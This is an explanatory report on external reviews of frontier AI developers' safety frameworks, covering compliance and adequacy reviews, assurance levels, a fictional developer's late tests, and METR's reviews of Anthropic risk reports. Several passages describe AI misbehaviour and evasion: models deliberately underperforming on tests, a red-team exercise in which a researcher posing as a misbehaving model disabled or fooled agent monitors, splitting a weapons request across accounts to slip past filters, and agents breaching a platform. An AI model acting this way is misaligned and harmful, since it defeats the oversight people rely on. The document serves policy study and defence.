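# External reviews of frontier AI developers' safety practices: scope, evidence, timing and review programmes

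## What external reviews of AI developers' safety practices are

An external review is an examination of an AI developer's safety practices by a person or body outside the company. In this report, "developers" means frontier AI developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that build general-purpose AI models at or near the state of the art. Many of them publish a safety framework, a policy for identifying severe risks from their models and keeping those risks acceptable. These are catastrophic risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI systems. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies with a published framework in May 2025. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now rest partly on such frameworks,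 according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Most of a framework still consists of promises a company has made about its own conduct, and readers cannot tell from the document whether the company keeps them.

### What a safety framework contains

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, has the usual parts. It opens with four capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before stronger precautions are needed. A model crosses the lower of the two weapons thresholds if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use potentially catastrophic chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the higher one if it could substitute for one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could design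 novel weapons of this kind. Another threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access and capacity for subterfuge to make serious sabotage plausible. The last covers automated research, and Anthropic would treat it as crossed if, among other possibilities, its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a cost within a factor of five.

The company assesses a model with tests called evaluations, some of which measure what the model can do and others how it tends to behave. Anthropic has committed to publishing the results every three to six months in a risk report, its own assessment of the risks its models pose and the safeguards in place. The safeguards for the lower weapons threshold include automatic filters on what the model will answer, access controls, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security measures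 against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, approve each risk report and decide what the company may develop or deploy. They then share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body. The board and the Trust must approve the decision themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies already create.

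Much of Anthropic's policy does not bind the company. It includes recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic says it cannot follow alone, and a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". A reviewer must therefore first separate the binding commitments from the rest. Anthropic does promise to check its own implementation of the policy regularly, and to commission a third party about once a year to assess whether it kept to the main procedural commitments.

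Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, regardless of release plans. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classified its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level, and accepted that it therefore needed stronger safeguards.

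### Why so few people can see whether a developer complies

An outsider can read the framework and try the public product, but cannot learn from either what day the tests ended or whether the responsible officer had the results when approving the model. Outsiders have no product to try when a model is never released to the public, or when a developer uses a model inside its own company, which is known as internal deployment.

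Published test results are of limited help. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld an unwelcome finding. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the research nonprofit Transluce, called transparency "quite poor overall right now". Developers have good reason not to publish everything. A detailed account of how a model might help someone make a pathogen would itself help them make one, and a full description of a company's security would help a thief. Brundage and colleagues expect this information gap to widen, because developers may keep their most dangerous systems in-house and more capable models may learn to underperform on tests deliberately, which makes their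 outputs a poorer guide to what they can do.

Like outsiders, people inside the company often cannot tell whether it is following its safety framework. Homewood and colleagues describe a gap in knowledge between the staff who carry out a framework and nearly everyone else, including senior management, the board and employees on other projects. A board relies on someone to report a skipped test, and the person best placed to report it may be the one who skipped it. Research that Homewood and colleagues cite suggests that employees keep quiet because they fear retaliation or believe that speaking up will change nothing. It also suggests that groups may act dishonestly together when they share a reward, which is a concern at companies whose staff gain from every successful launch.

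Anthropic has tried to narrow this gap. It promises to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, accept anonymous reports of non-compliance, and update the board on those anonymous reports every quarter. These measures are sensible, but each depends on an employee noticing a lapse and being willing to report it.

One set of real lapses is well documented, by the company itself. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) keeps a notice from October 2024 that lists where it fell short of the first version of its policy. It finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain the tests did not establish the safety margin that the policy required, and in another case the company replaced the specified tasks with different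 ones under an ambiguous rule. Anthropic judged that all of this posed minimal risk, and it may well have been right. It also concluded that it needed a better process for tracking its own compliance. But the company itself decided what counted as a lapse and how much each one mattered, and outsiders probably could not have learned of the three-day delay unless it disclosed it.

### Reviews, audits and levels of assurance

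A company can review its own safety practices, which is cheaper than an external review and keeps confidential information inside the company. Homewood and colleagues suggest doing an internal review before the external one, so that staff can fix the obvious problems first. But the people who want reassurance have little reason to trust an internal review. Brundage and colleagues point to the pressure that a developer's desire to release models quickly puts on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. They also raise the risk of groupthink, which can affect a close team even when nobody has a bad motive.

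External reviewers may come from accounting firms, law firms, consultancies, security companies, or organisations that specialise in testing AI models, but none of these is an obvious fit. Homewood and colleagues rate the large accounting firms high on compliance experience and low on knowledge of frontier AI, and give specialist testers such as METR and Apollo Research the opposite ratings. Using any external reviewer also takes up senior staff's time, requires lawyers to vet documents, and increases the number of people who could leak how the company protects its models.

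The terms "review" and "audit" overlap, and writers in this field use them inconsistently. Homewood and colleagues reserve "compliance audit" mainly for checks against legal obligations, such as the independent audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of large online platforms. They prefer "review" where a company has set its own standard, and say that audits tend to be more formal and give more confidence. Brundage and colleagues call their proposal "auditing" even where no law requires it. They define it as verification (confirming that a specific claim is true) combined with evaluation of a company's systems and practices against a standard, both based on deep and secure access to non-public information. "Review" is the broader term and covers both uses of "audit".

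How much confidence a review's conclusion deserves matters more than what the review is called. The technical term for this confidence is assurance, and accountants recognise two grades of it. For limited assurance, the reviewer mostly asks questions and compares documents, does comparatively little testing, and reports that nothing came to light to suggest that the company broke its rules. For reasonable assurance, the reviewer collects enough evidence to state that the company complied in all important respects. Reasonable assurance is the stronger grade, although it still falls short of certainty. A reader who sees only the word "reviewed" in a press release cannot know which grade the reviewer gave.

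Brundage and colleagues think two grades of assurance are too few for AI and propose four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. At higher levels, auditors rely less on the company's word, and at the highest they could rule out serious deception as well as honest error. In January 2026, they judged that the best work in the industry reached only AAL-1 and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. If they are right, even a careful review today depends partly on trusting the company.

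### How the questions became pressing

In May 2025, Homewood and colleagues knew of two companies, Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, that had committed to commissioning compliance reviews, which check whether a developer does what its framework requires. They found no practical guidance on how to conduct one. They posed six questions: who conducts the review, what information the reviewer may use, how to assess compliance, what to disclose, how the findings should affect development and release, and when to conduct the review. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues widened the subject from a company's compliance with its own policy to its overall safety and security, and added the scale of assurance.

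In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited that incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards, and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. A reviewer of OpenAI's compliance would therefore have had to establish which version of the rules applied on which day. By November, OpenAI was describing a safety review at each step from research to internal use and from internal use to release (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

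Outside pressure also grew. In late September the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, which also reports OpenAI's agreements to give four outside organisations deep access to its internal systems. At the end of November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* lists mandatory risk assessments and independent testing and auditing among Amodei's five principles. Companies that had treated outside scrutiny as optional were now arranging it hurriedly, while few of the six questions had settled answers.

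### A fictional developer, and two ways to get it wrong

Larkfield is a fictional developer, used here because real developers do not publish the records needed to compare one kind of review with another. In one year it put 20 models into use, 8 publicly and 12 only inside the company. Under its safety framework, before anyone used a model, it had to pass dangerous-capability tests, which check for abilities such as helping to build a weapon, and a named officer had to sign it off. Staff followed this rule for 18 models. The other two, both internal, went into use before their tests were finished, one at the end of month 2 and one at the end of month 8.

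Larkfield therefore broke its framework twice. The two models, which no customer ever used, may have been harmless and may have passed their tests a week later, but the framework required testing first.

A review that clears Larkfield is a false pass, because it finds compliance where there was none. (Homewood and colleagues call this a "false positive", which can mislead readers used to medicine, where a positive result means that the doctor found something.) A false pass can happen without dishonesty. If the reviewer examines 5 of the 20 models, picked at random, the chance of missing both models that were tested late is (15 × 14) ÷ (20 × 19), or about 55%. With 10 models it falls to 24%. Getting it below 5% requires examining 16 models, and even that assumes the reviewer recognises every late test in the sample. A reviewer who found nothing in five models could truthfully give the negative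 statement of limited assurance, but it would be very weak evidence that Larkfield had complied.

Reviewers also have a financial incentive to please the company. The company usually chooses and pays the reviewer, and Homewood and colleagues note that auditors like to keep large clients, especially if they also sell them other services. Reviewers' desire to protect their reputation counteracts this incentive, but no one knows how strongly in a young market where few reviewers have a long record to protect.

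The opposite error is a false failure, a finding that a compliant developer broke its rules. A second hypothetical company is identical to Larkfield except that all 20 models finished their tests on time. For one of them, the testers finished on a Friday, the model went into use on Saturday, and someone filed the report on Monday. A reviewer who has only the filing date will record a breach that never took place. If the reviewer has a 5% chance of misreading any one model's record, inspecting all 20 will produce at least one false failure about 64% of the time. Checking more models therefore makes false passes less likely but, if the records are poor, makes false failures more likely. Vague promises make both errors more likely, because the reviewer must first decide what the developer promised. Homewood and colleagues point out that OpenAI's original 2023 framework described its own risk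 thresholds as "speculative".

A false failure can bring a company undeserved bad publicity and perhaps an unnecessary delay, while a false pass leaves the lapse in place and gives the board and the public a reason to stop looking. A false pass seems worse where the risks are catastrophic, and it is also harder to correct. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors before the auditor publishes. The company with the Friday tests would certainly use it, but Larkfield would have no motive to tell a reviewer that its clean result was a mistake.

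## Which question a review answers and how much of the company it examines

External reviews can serve three different purposes. A compliance review checks whether the developer follows its safety framework. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework, as the developer carries it out, is enough to control the risks. Verification is narrower and checks whether specific statements the developer has published are true. A developer could call any of these an external review in a press release, and it can pass one and fail another in the same year.

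Larkfield, the fictional developer that ran two tests late, would fail a compliance review. Suppose its website also says that every model it has released to the public passed its tests first. A reviewer who only verified public statements would rightly confirm this, because the two models it tested late stayed inside the company. Neither review would show whether the tests are good. If they consist of forty multiple-choice questions about microbiology, a model could pass them and still be able to help someone make a weapon, even if Larkfield ran every test on time and kept all its promises.

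Brundage and colleagues want auditors to go beyond verification and judge a company against its stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. The comparison with best practice tests whether the company's own policy is adequate, since that policy may fall well below what its peers do. Homewood and colleagues assess only compliance and leave adequacy to separate work. Both choices are defensible, but many readers will take a favourable compliance result to mean that the company is safe.

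### Why compliance does not establish safety

The argument from "it complies" to "it is safe" needs at least five premises:

1. The framework covers every severe risk that the company's models pose.
2. Its thresholds sit at the right level, and the company's tests can tell when a model crosses one.
3. The safeguards it requires are strong enough to make the risk acceptable.
4. The company did what the framework requires.
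5. Nothing important has changed since the reviewer looked.

If all five premises hold, the conclusion follows. A compliance review supplies evidence for only one of them, that the company did what the framework requires. Suppose a reader thinks each premise is 90% likely and treats them as independent. The probability that all five hold is then about 59%. A compliance review that removed all doubt about the company's conduct would raise it to about 66%. The numbers are invented, and a company may be safe even if one of the premises is false, but someone who doubts the framework itself gains little from learning that the company follows it.

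The framework may leave out a category of risk. None of the four capability thresholds in Anthropic's current policy concerns large cyberattacks, the risk for which OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. A reader could therefore learn little about that risk from Anthropic's full compliance with the thresholds. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it odd that Anthropic still left cyber risks out of the core threat models in its August 2026 risk report, although he understood the argument that such attacks might not be catastrophic enough on their own.

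Tests can measure the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, gives the example of a biological weapons test with questions about pathogens, which may capture only general knowledge of microbiology. A company that runs this test on schedule and files the result still complies with its framework. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate review conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them.

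If Larkfield's framework required tests only before a public release, a compliance reviewer would find nothing wrong with the same year, 20 models and two late tests. Larkfield would still comply even if it never tested its 12 internal models. A table ranking companies by compliance would then place this version of Larkfield above the real one, which tested 18 models on time. Publishing such a table would therefore reward companies for promising less.

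Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints from the critic Nathan Calvin. Calvin says that Anthropic supplemented its Responsible Scaling Policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, a reviewer who checked Anthropic only against the weaker document could clear the company regardless of how it used its models internally.

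A company can also weaken its framework shortly before a review. Suppose both of Larkfield's late tests finished a week after staff began using the models. In month 11 the company changes its rule from "before anyone uses the model" to "within 30 days of first use", and the reviewer arrives in month 12. Both tests comply with the new rule but breached the one in force in months 2 and 8. A careful reviewer will apply the earlier rule, but the following year the looser rule is in force from the first day, so tests that finish a week late by the old standard will comply.

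A company can loosen its framework and still get a clean result. The reviewer can partly address this by listing every change the company made to the framework during the period and saying which ones reduced its obligations. This takes little effort and does not require an opinion on whether the new rules are good enough, and it lets readers see the loosening even when the result is clean.

### What changed in Anthropic's policy

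Rewriting a safety policy can greatly change what a compliance reviewer is able to find, as version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, shows. In a 2024 statement reproduced in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic said it was maintaining its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". According to Calvin's list, version 3.0 abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk.

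Anthropic would have breached the older version of its policy by training a model without adequate safeguards, although a reviewer would have found it hard to decide what counted as "adequate". Under the newer version, the same conduct might break no rule. A favourable compliance result from 2026 therefore does not mean what it would have meant in 2025. This does not imply that Anthropic rewrote its policy with a reviewer in mind, and a modest promise that a company keeps may well be worth more than an ambitious one that it would drop under pressure.

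The duties that remain binding are largely procedural, such as publishing risk reports on schedule with the right approvals, and a reviewer can check them from dates and signatures. The difficult judgement, whether the risk is low, is now made in the risk report. A compliance reviewer could confirm that every report came out on time without learning whether any of them was right, so somebody also has to review what the reports say.

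Anthropic's promises about outside review follow the same division. It has firmly promised to have outsiders check its procedures, but it has left at least some of the outside scrutiny of its reasoning to the discretion of its independent governance body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. By May 2025, the company had committed to outside compliance reviews, and it retains that commitment as the roughly annual check on its procedures. Its policy at the time also committed it to seek feedback from external experts on its capability and safeguards reports. Review of the risk reports has developed separately. Version 3.2, of 29 April 2026, gave the Trust a bigger role in external review, according to Signal and Syntax (2026), a news briefing site. Zvi notes that the Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out, and he thought it should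 at least do so next time.

### The case for starting with compliance

Despite these limits, there are good reasons to begin with compliance. The company has already written the standard, so the reviewer does not have to decide how much risk of a biological attack society should tolerate. An adequacy review can hardly avoid that question, and reviewers have few agreed methods for answering it. The Frontier Model Forum observes that no technical standards exist for testing frontier capabilities, so assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare. Two competent reviewers may disagree about whether Larkfield's tests are good enough, but they should agree on whether the company followed its own rule once they have read the rule and the dates of the tests. Agreement is less certain when a commitment is vaguely worded.

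An adequacy review also depends on knowing what the company actually does. Proof that a certain kind of pre-release test would catch a dangerous model would be worth little if staff regularly skipped the test.

Compliance reviews may also change behaviour before anyone reads the results. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees perform better when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior management. Most of this research comes from other industries, so it is only suggestive for AI developers. Reviews could also influence competitors, because some developers define acceptable risk partly by what other companies have already deployed. A company with evidence that its rivals follow their safety frameworks would have less reason to rush out an untested model.

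The main danger of starting with compliance is that a company will stop there. Companies that have promised little can most easily obtain a certificate of compliance, and Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". Starting with compliance is reasonable for a company's first full review, provided the reviewer reports changes to the framework and says plainly that the result is not a finding of safety. But it is a poor reason to postpone adequacy reviews, because different people can do the two kinds of work at the same time. Since late 2025, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, has shown that an outsider can usefully examine a developer's reasoning without waiting for a compliance review.

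### The Frontier Model Forum's three functions

Developers already pay for or permit much outside work on their models. The Frontier Model Forum sorts this work into three functions, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation. The Forum explicitly excludes regulatory compliance and broader auditing, so its categories mostly concern how well a developer has assessed its own models.

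Confirmation means checking the developer's own assessment, and the Forum describes three ways to do it. In replication testing, the assessor reruns the developer's tests, usually those with surprising results or scores close to a threshold. This can uncover mistakes in the original scoring or show that small changes in a question's wording alter the answer. In a methodology review, the assessor studies whether the tests are designed to measure the danger they are meant to measure. METR did this kind of work for OpenAI in 2025, when it made recommendations about the experiments behind the company's gpt-oss models. In a holistic review, the assessor follows the whole chain of reasoning from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe enough, and looks for weak steps, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

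To test robustness, assessors choose their own methods. They might design new tests or attack the safeguards as a criminal would. If Larkfield's biology tests consisted only of written questions, an outside assessor could give novices a realistic laboratory planning task and see how much the model helped them. Using different methods is a better way to catch something the developer's whole team has overlooked than repeating the same tests.

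Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff it lacks, such as a specialist in a classified subject. The Forum acknowledges that this work is less about evaluating safety claims. It may improve the developer's assessment, but an outsider who helps write an assessment has not independently reviewed it. A company that says "We worked with external experts" could mean any of the three functions, so readers need to know which one it means.

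Replication comes closest to verification, while the other confirmatory work and the robustness tests mainly address adequacy. Confirmation can also include checking that tests matched the company's internal requirements, which covers a small part of compliance. The Forum acknowledges that documents describe how a company intends its safeguards to work, so a reviewer who reads them without testing the safeguards cannot learn how those safeguards perform under attack.

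### METR's and SecureBio's reviews of risk reports

METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are mostly holistic. The first covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which describes the pilot as practice for possible future obligations under the company's policy. The report assesses the risk that Anthropic's deployed models might, without anyone's instruction, take actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and concludes that this risk is very low but not fully negligible. Two other Anthropic staff members wrote an internal review. METR's reviewers read redacted and unredacted drafts, sent the company written questions and interviewed staff, and they agreed with the report's assessment (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

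Anthropic supplied the argument and most of the evidence, and METR judged whether the argument was sound. METR was not asked whether Anthropic had followed its policy. METR distinguishes this kind of review from an assessment in which it builds its own case about a model's risks.

The next report concerned sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers saw the unredacted text, including five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, as well as a draft internal review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. They found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, and they named places where more analysis would have improved it. Anthropic revised the report during the process, and METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions, each with an appendix on the differences.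 Publishing both reviews is good practice, because a reader with only the second could not tell how much Anthropic had changed after hearing from its reviewers.

METR's review of May 2026 is the most instructive because METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but rejected the argument for it. For each threat, Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 covers the threat itself, the models concerned, the safeguards and the company's overall assessment. In the part on automated research, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Anthropic based much of this argument on a survey of how staff used the model.

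METR (2026) thought that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. METR's own earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one, a small factual error of the kind verification is meant to catch, though one answer can matter in a small survey. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument concentrated on the full automation of research, while AI could become dangerous earlier by greatly speeding up research that people still directed.

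METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including the results of its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. The lack of public reports is weaker evidence than a test, although people would probably have noticed if a model had taken over an entire field of research. Evidence that appeared after release cannot justify the decision to release. A summary saying only that METR agrees the risk is very low would be accurate, but it would omit that METR probably would not have agreed based on the report alone, which is the most useful finding for anyone who wants to know how well Anthropic assesses its own models.

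METR published two more reviews in the autumn, both of sections in Anthropic's August report. The first, on 20 October, covered misalignment in high-stakes settings, and Zvi summarised it as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk was low. The second, on 5 November, again covered automated research. On the same day, METR released a study in which it did its own analysis of Anthropic's data instead of judging a case that the company had written.

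That study examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speed came from AI. METR had about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). It estimated that the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR cautioned that the acceleration might apply only to tasks that a computer can grade, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it was (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*). METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the change, and its best guess was that AI itself did.

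Anthropic redacted much of the detail. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but defended the redactions, saying the material was commercially sensitive and might help other companies to accelerate too. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his reply in full.

Although METR set out to measure speed, its result soon raised a question about compliance. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the study alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" had apparently "already been crossed". If she is right, a compliance reviewer would want to know when Anthropic recognised this and whether it then did everything the policy requires. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its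 own analysis, including where it stood against the policy. A reviewer who only checked that reports appeared on time would have had no reason to ask whether the threshold had been crossed.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological safety, has reviewed an Anthropic risk report in that field. SecureBio's report describes an arrangement in which an assessor receives all the non-public data behind the company's determination, can ask follow-up questions, and then publishes conclusions about the risk. This would allow a much firmer judgement than the published evidence does. However, SecureBio's reviews are narrow. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish them, while METR, which now has staff working inside the company, does not need permission to publish its own.

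Outside reviewers have also examined some risks more than others. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave outside assessors a near-final version to examine for some dangers, including autonomous action, but it disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities. Anthropic's own conclusion about those capabilities relied heavily on a small group of experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. A favourable review of one section of a risk report does not support the sections that no outsider examined.

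### Model, system or whole company

Whoever commissions a review must also decide how much to examine. The smallest unit is a model, the trained network on its own. A system, such as a public chatbot, is a model plus the instructions, filters, tools and monitoring that surround it. A review of the whole company covers all its models and systems, including those only its staff use, along with its security and how it makes decisions.

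The choice of which models to examine can determine the result before the review begins. Suppose Larkfield hires a reviewer to examine its 8 public models, and the reviewer reads every record, reruns every test and makes no mistakes. Both late tests concern internal models, so the reviewer cannot find either one, even with more time or more access to the public models. A random sample of 8 from all 20 models would have had about a 65% chance of including at least one that was tested late (the chance of missing both is 12 × 11 ÷ (20 × 19), or 35%). The reviewer can truthfully report that the public models fully complied, but a reader who takes this as a finding about Larkfield as a whole will be wrong.

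Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, a wrong conclusion about the whole that comes from treating a part or a simplified version of it as sufficient. Larkfield's case is an example of portfolio blindness, in which the reviewer examines some of a company's models and overlooks the others. The same error can distort judgements about the whole industry. According to Zvi, someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can still argue that progress has not accelerated, apart from one jump, but that argument is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included.

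Configuration drift is a difference that develops between the system someone tested and the system people use. Suppose Larkfield tests a chatbot in March with a strict filter and no internet access. In April an engineer loosens the filter because it was blocking harmless chemistry homework, and in June the company adds a web browser. The model's weights don't change, so a review of the model would still appear current, but the March tests provide little evidence about the system in June. Brundage and colleagues propose stating the assumptions behind each finding and letting the finding lapse when those assumptions no longer hold.

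A system can also be unsafe when each of its parts passes its own test. Larkfield's model might refuse to give complete instructions for a weapon, and its filter might reliably stop any single message that contains dangerous detail. A patient user could still divide the request into twenty innocent-looking questions and send them from several accounts. The user would get the instructions because nothing connects the messages to one another. A reviewer has to attack the complete system to find this weakness.

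Finally, strong security around a product does not show that the company is equally secure inside. Customers may face strict limits while hundreds of employees, or AI agents working on their behalf, can reach the weights through an internal tool. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, and with modest effort disabled or fooled the software that monitors the company's agents. However, METR (2026) adds that monitors able to read the researcher's notes and planning would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so current models would find it very hard to do the same. A review of Anthropic's public products alone could not have established either finding.

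Contractor use makes it harder to define what counts as the product under review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for 11 months on this traffic, and that Anthropic later downgraded the verdict it had given in February. A reviewer who tried the public product in those months would presumably have found the filters working. The filters may have been effective, but they did not cover everyone using the models.

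### Models, hardware and governance

Brundage and colleagues trace a company's risk to its digital systems, its computing hardware and its governance practices, and to how these affect one another. Reviewers can assess the digital systems by examining the models, the surrounding software and the test results. For the hardware, they look at the chips and data centres, including who can access the machines that store the weights and how the company allocates computing power. For governance, they ask who makes decisions, what information those people have, and whether anyone can stop a release.

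Larkfield's lapses show why a reviewer may need all three. The testing records show when the tests finished, the logs of the company's computers show when staff began to use the model, and the approval records show whether the officer signed and what the officer knew at the time. A specialist in model testing could examine a good set of results for one of the late models and miss the breach, because it appears only when someone compares the test date with the date of first use.

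A reviewer who wants to examine every model can also use the hardware records to look for models missing from the company's list. The company normally supplies that list, and if Larkfield left a model off, by mistake or on purpose, the governance records might not mention it either. But a large model takes a lot of computing power to train and run, so heavy use that matches nothing on the list would be a reason to ask more questions. This check is far from conclusive, since a small model's computing use could go unnoticed among the company's other work.

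Brundage and colleagues accept that individual audits may concentrate on particular areas, so long as the audits together cover all three lenses. That works if someone tracks what remains uncovered. Otherwise a company could commission a security audit and a model evaluation each year, receive good results from both, and never have anyone examine how it decides to release a model.

### The cost of examining the whole company

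A company-wide review takes longer than a narrower one, and reviewers usually charge more the longer they work. Homewood and colleagues add that a review may take longer when the relevant information is scattered among several teams, which is more likely when the scope is wide. Some costs, such as negotiating the terms, barely change with the scope. Widening a review may therefore cost a large developer less than it expects, while a small developer may struggle to afford even a narrow review.

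Security is a more serious objection, because a wider review gives outsiders more information that they could leak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at publicly traded companies between 2000 and 2020. The figure covers many kinds of supplier over two decades, so it does not give the risk of one careful review, but it is a good reason to limit what each reviewer can see. Companies can divide the work so that the person who studies the approval records never sees the security plans, and log which files each reviewer opens.

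Covering more of the company also makes it harder to examine each part in depth, and no single organisation is likely to have enough experts in AI testing, security and corporate governance. Brundage and colleagues suggest using consortia and subcontractors. Anthropic has tried a way to search widely with fewer resources. According to The Next Web, for one of its risk reports it gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and had the model write a review. A developer's own model is not an independent reviewer, but outside reviewers might use similar tools to decide where to look.

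METR's experience has led it to regard periodic assessment of a whole company as more promising than assessment of one model at release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that examined how four developers use AI internally, and it recommends that the whole industry adopt periodic outside assessments of this kind. The report states that METR did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. The pilot shows that several competing companies will let an outsider examine their internal use of AI, but it does not show that an outsider can catch a company that has something to hide.

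The trade-off between breadth and depth is less severe for simple checks. Suppose that Larkfield's reviewer has 200 working days. An even split allows 25 days for each of the 8 public models or 10 days for each of all 20 models. But comparing the date of the tests with the date of first use might take only half a day per model. The reviewer could check all 20 models this way in 10 days, find both lapses if the records are accurate, and still have almost 24 days for each public model. Deep technical work on the 12 internal models would take far longer, and the reviewer would have to reserve it for the few that seemed most dangerous. A company that refuses a full technical review of its internal models because of the cost cannot use the same reason to withhold a list of them with the relevant dates.

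## Documents, interviews and observation as evidence

A developer can easily supply a list of models with their test dates, but the reviewer needs a way to check it. Homewood and colleagues sort the available evidence into four kinds. Structural information describes how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural information covers its written processes and the paperwork they produce. Operational information covers what staff do day to day. Technical information comes from the models and the computers they run on, and raises separate questions of access.

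The categories depend on a source's subject rather than its form. An interview with the chief executive about who may stop a release is structural, one with the employee who runs the testing process is procedural, and one with an engineer about last week's tests is operational. The categories can overlap: Homewood and colleagues list system logs as technical sources but also mention logs when discussing procedural ones. A reviewer negotiating access would do better to name particular records than to ask for "procedural information".

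### Charts, minutes and signed statements

Structural sources include public statements, organisation charts, board minutes, earlier internal compliance reviews and interviews with senior executives. They also include written representations, where managers sign to confirm their responsibilities and what they have done. A reviewer can use these sources to work out who must approve a model, whom that person reports to and what the board heard. At Larkfield, the chart might show that the officer who signs off models reports to the head of product, whose bonus depends on releasing them. This would be a serious weakness that a reviewer could find in an afternoon.

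Board minutes let reviewers apply more demanding tests. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests looking for recorded occasions when the safety framework stopped or changed a decision, and for releases that went ahead despite a documented dissent or an unresolved safety concern. The paper is about internal audit, a checking function that reports to the company's board, but an external reviewer with unredacted minutes could apply the same tests. If the framework has never changed a decision, the minutes alone may not show whether the company never had a dangerous model or ignored the framework.

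Structural evidence is easy to collect because senior staff can hand over most of it as electronic files. Homewood and colleagues rate organisation charts and signed statements as low in confidentiality, and board minutes, executive interviews and earlier internal reviews as medium. Gomez and colleagues consider structural information the clearest case for giving auditors unrestricted access, since a leak would do only modest damage to the company's reputation.

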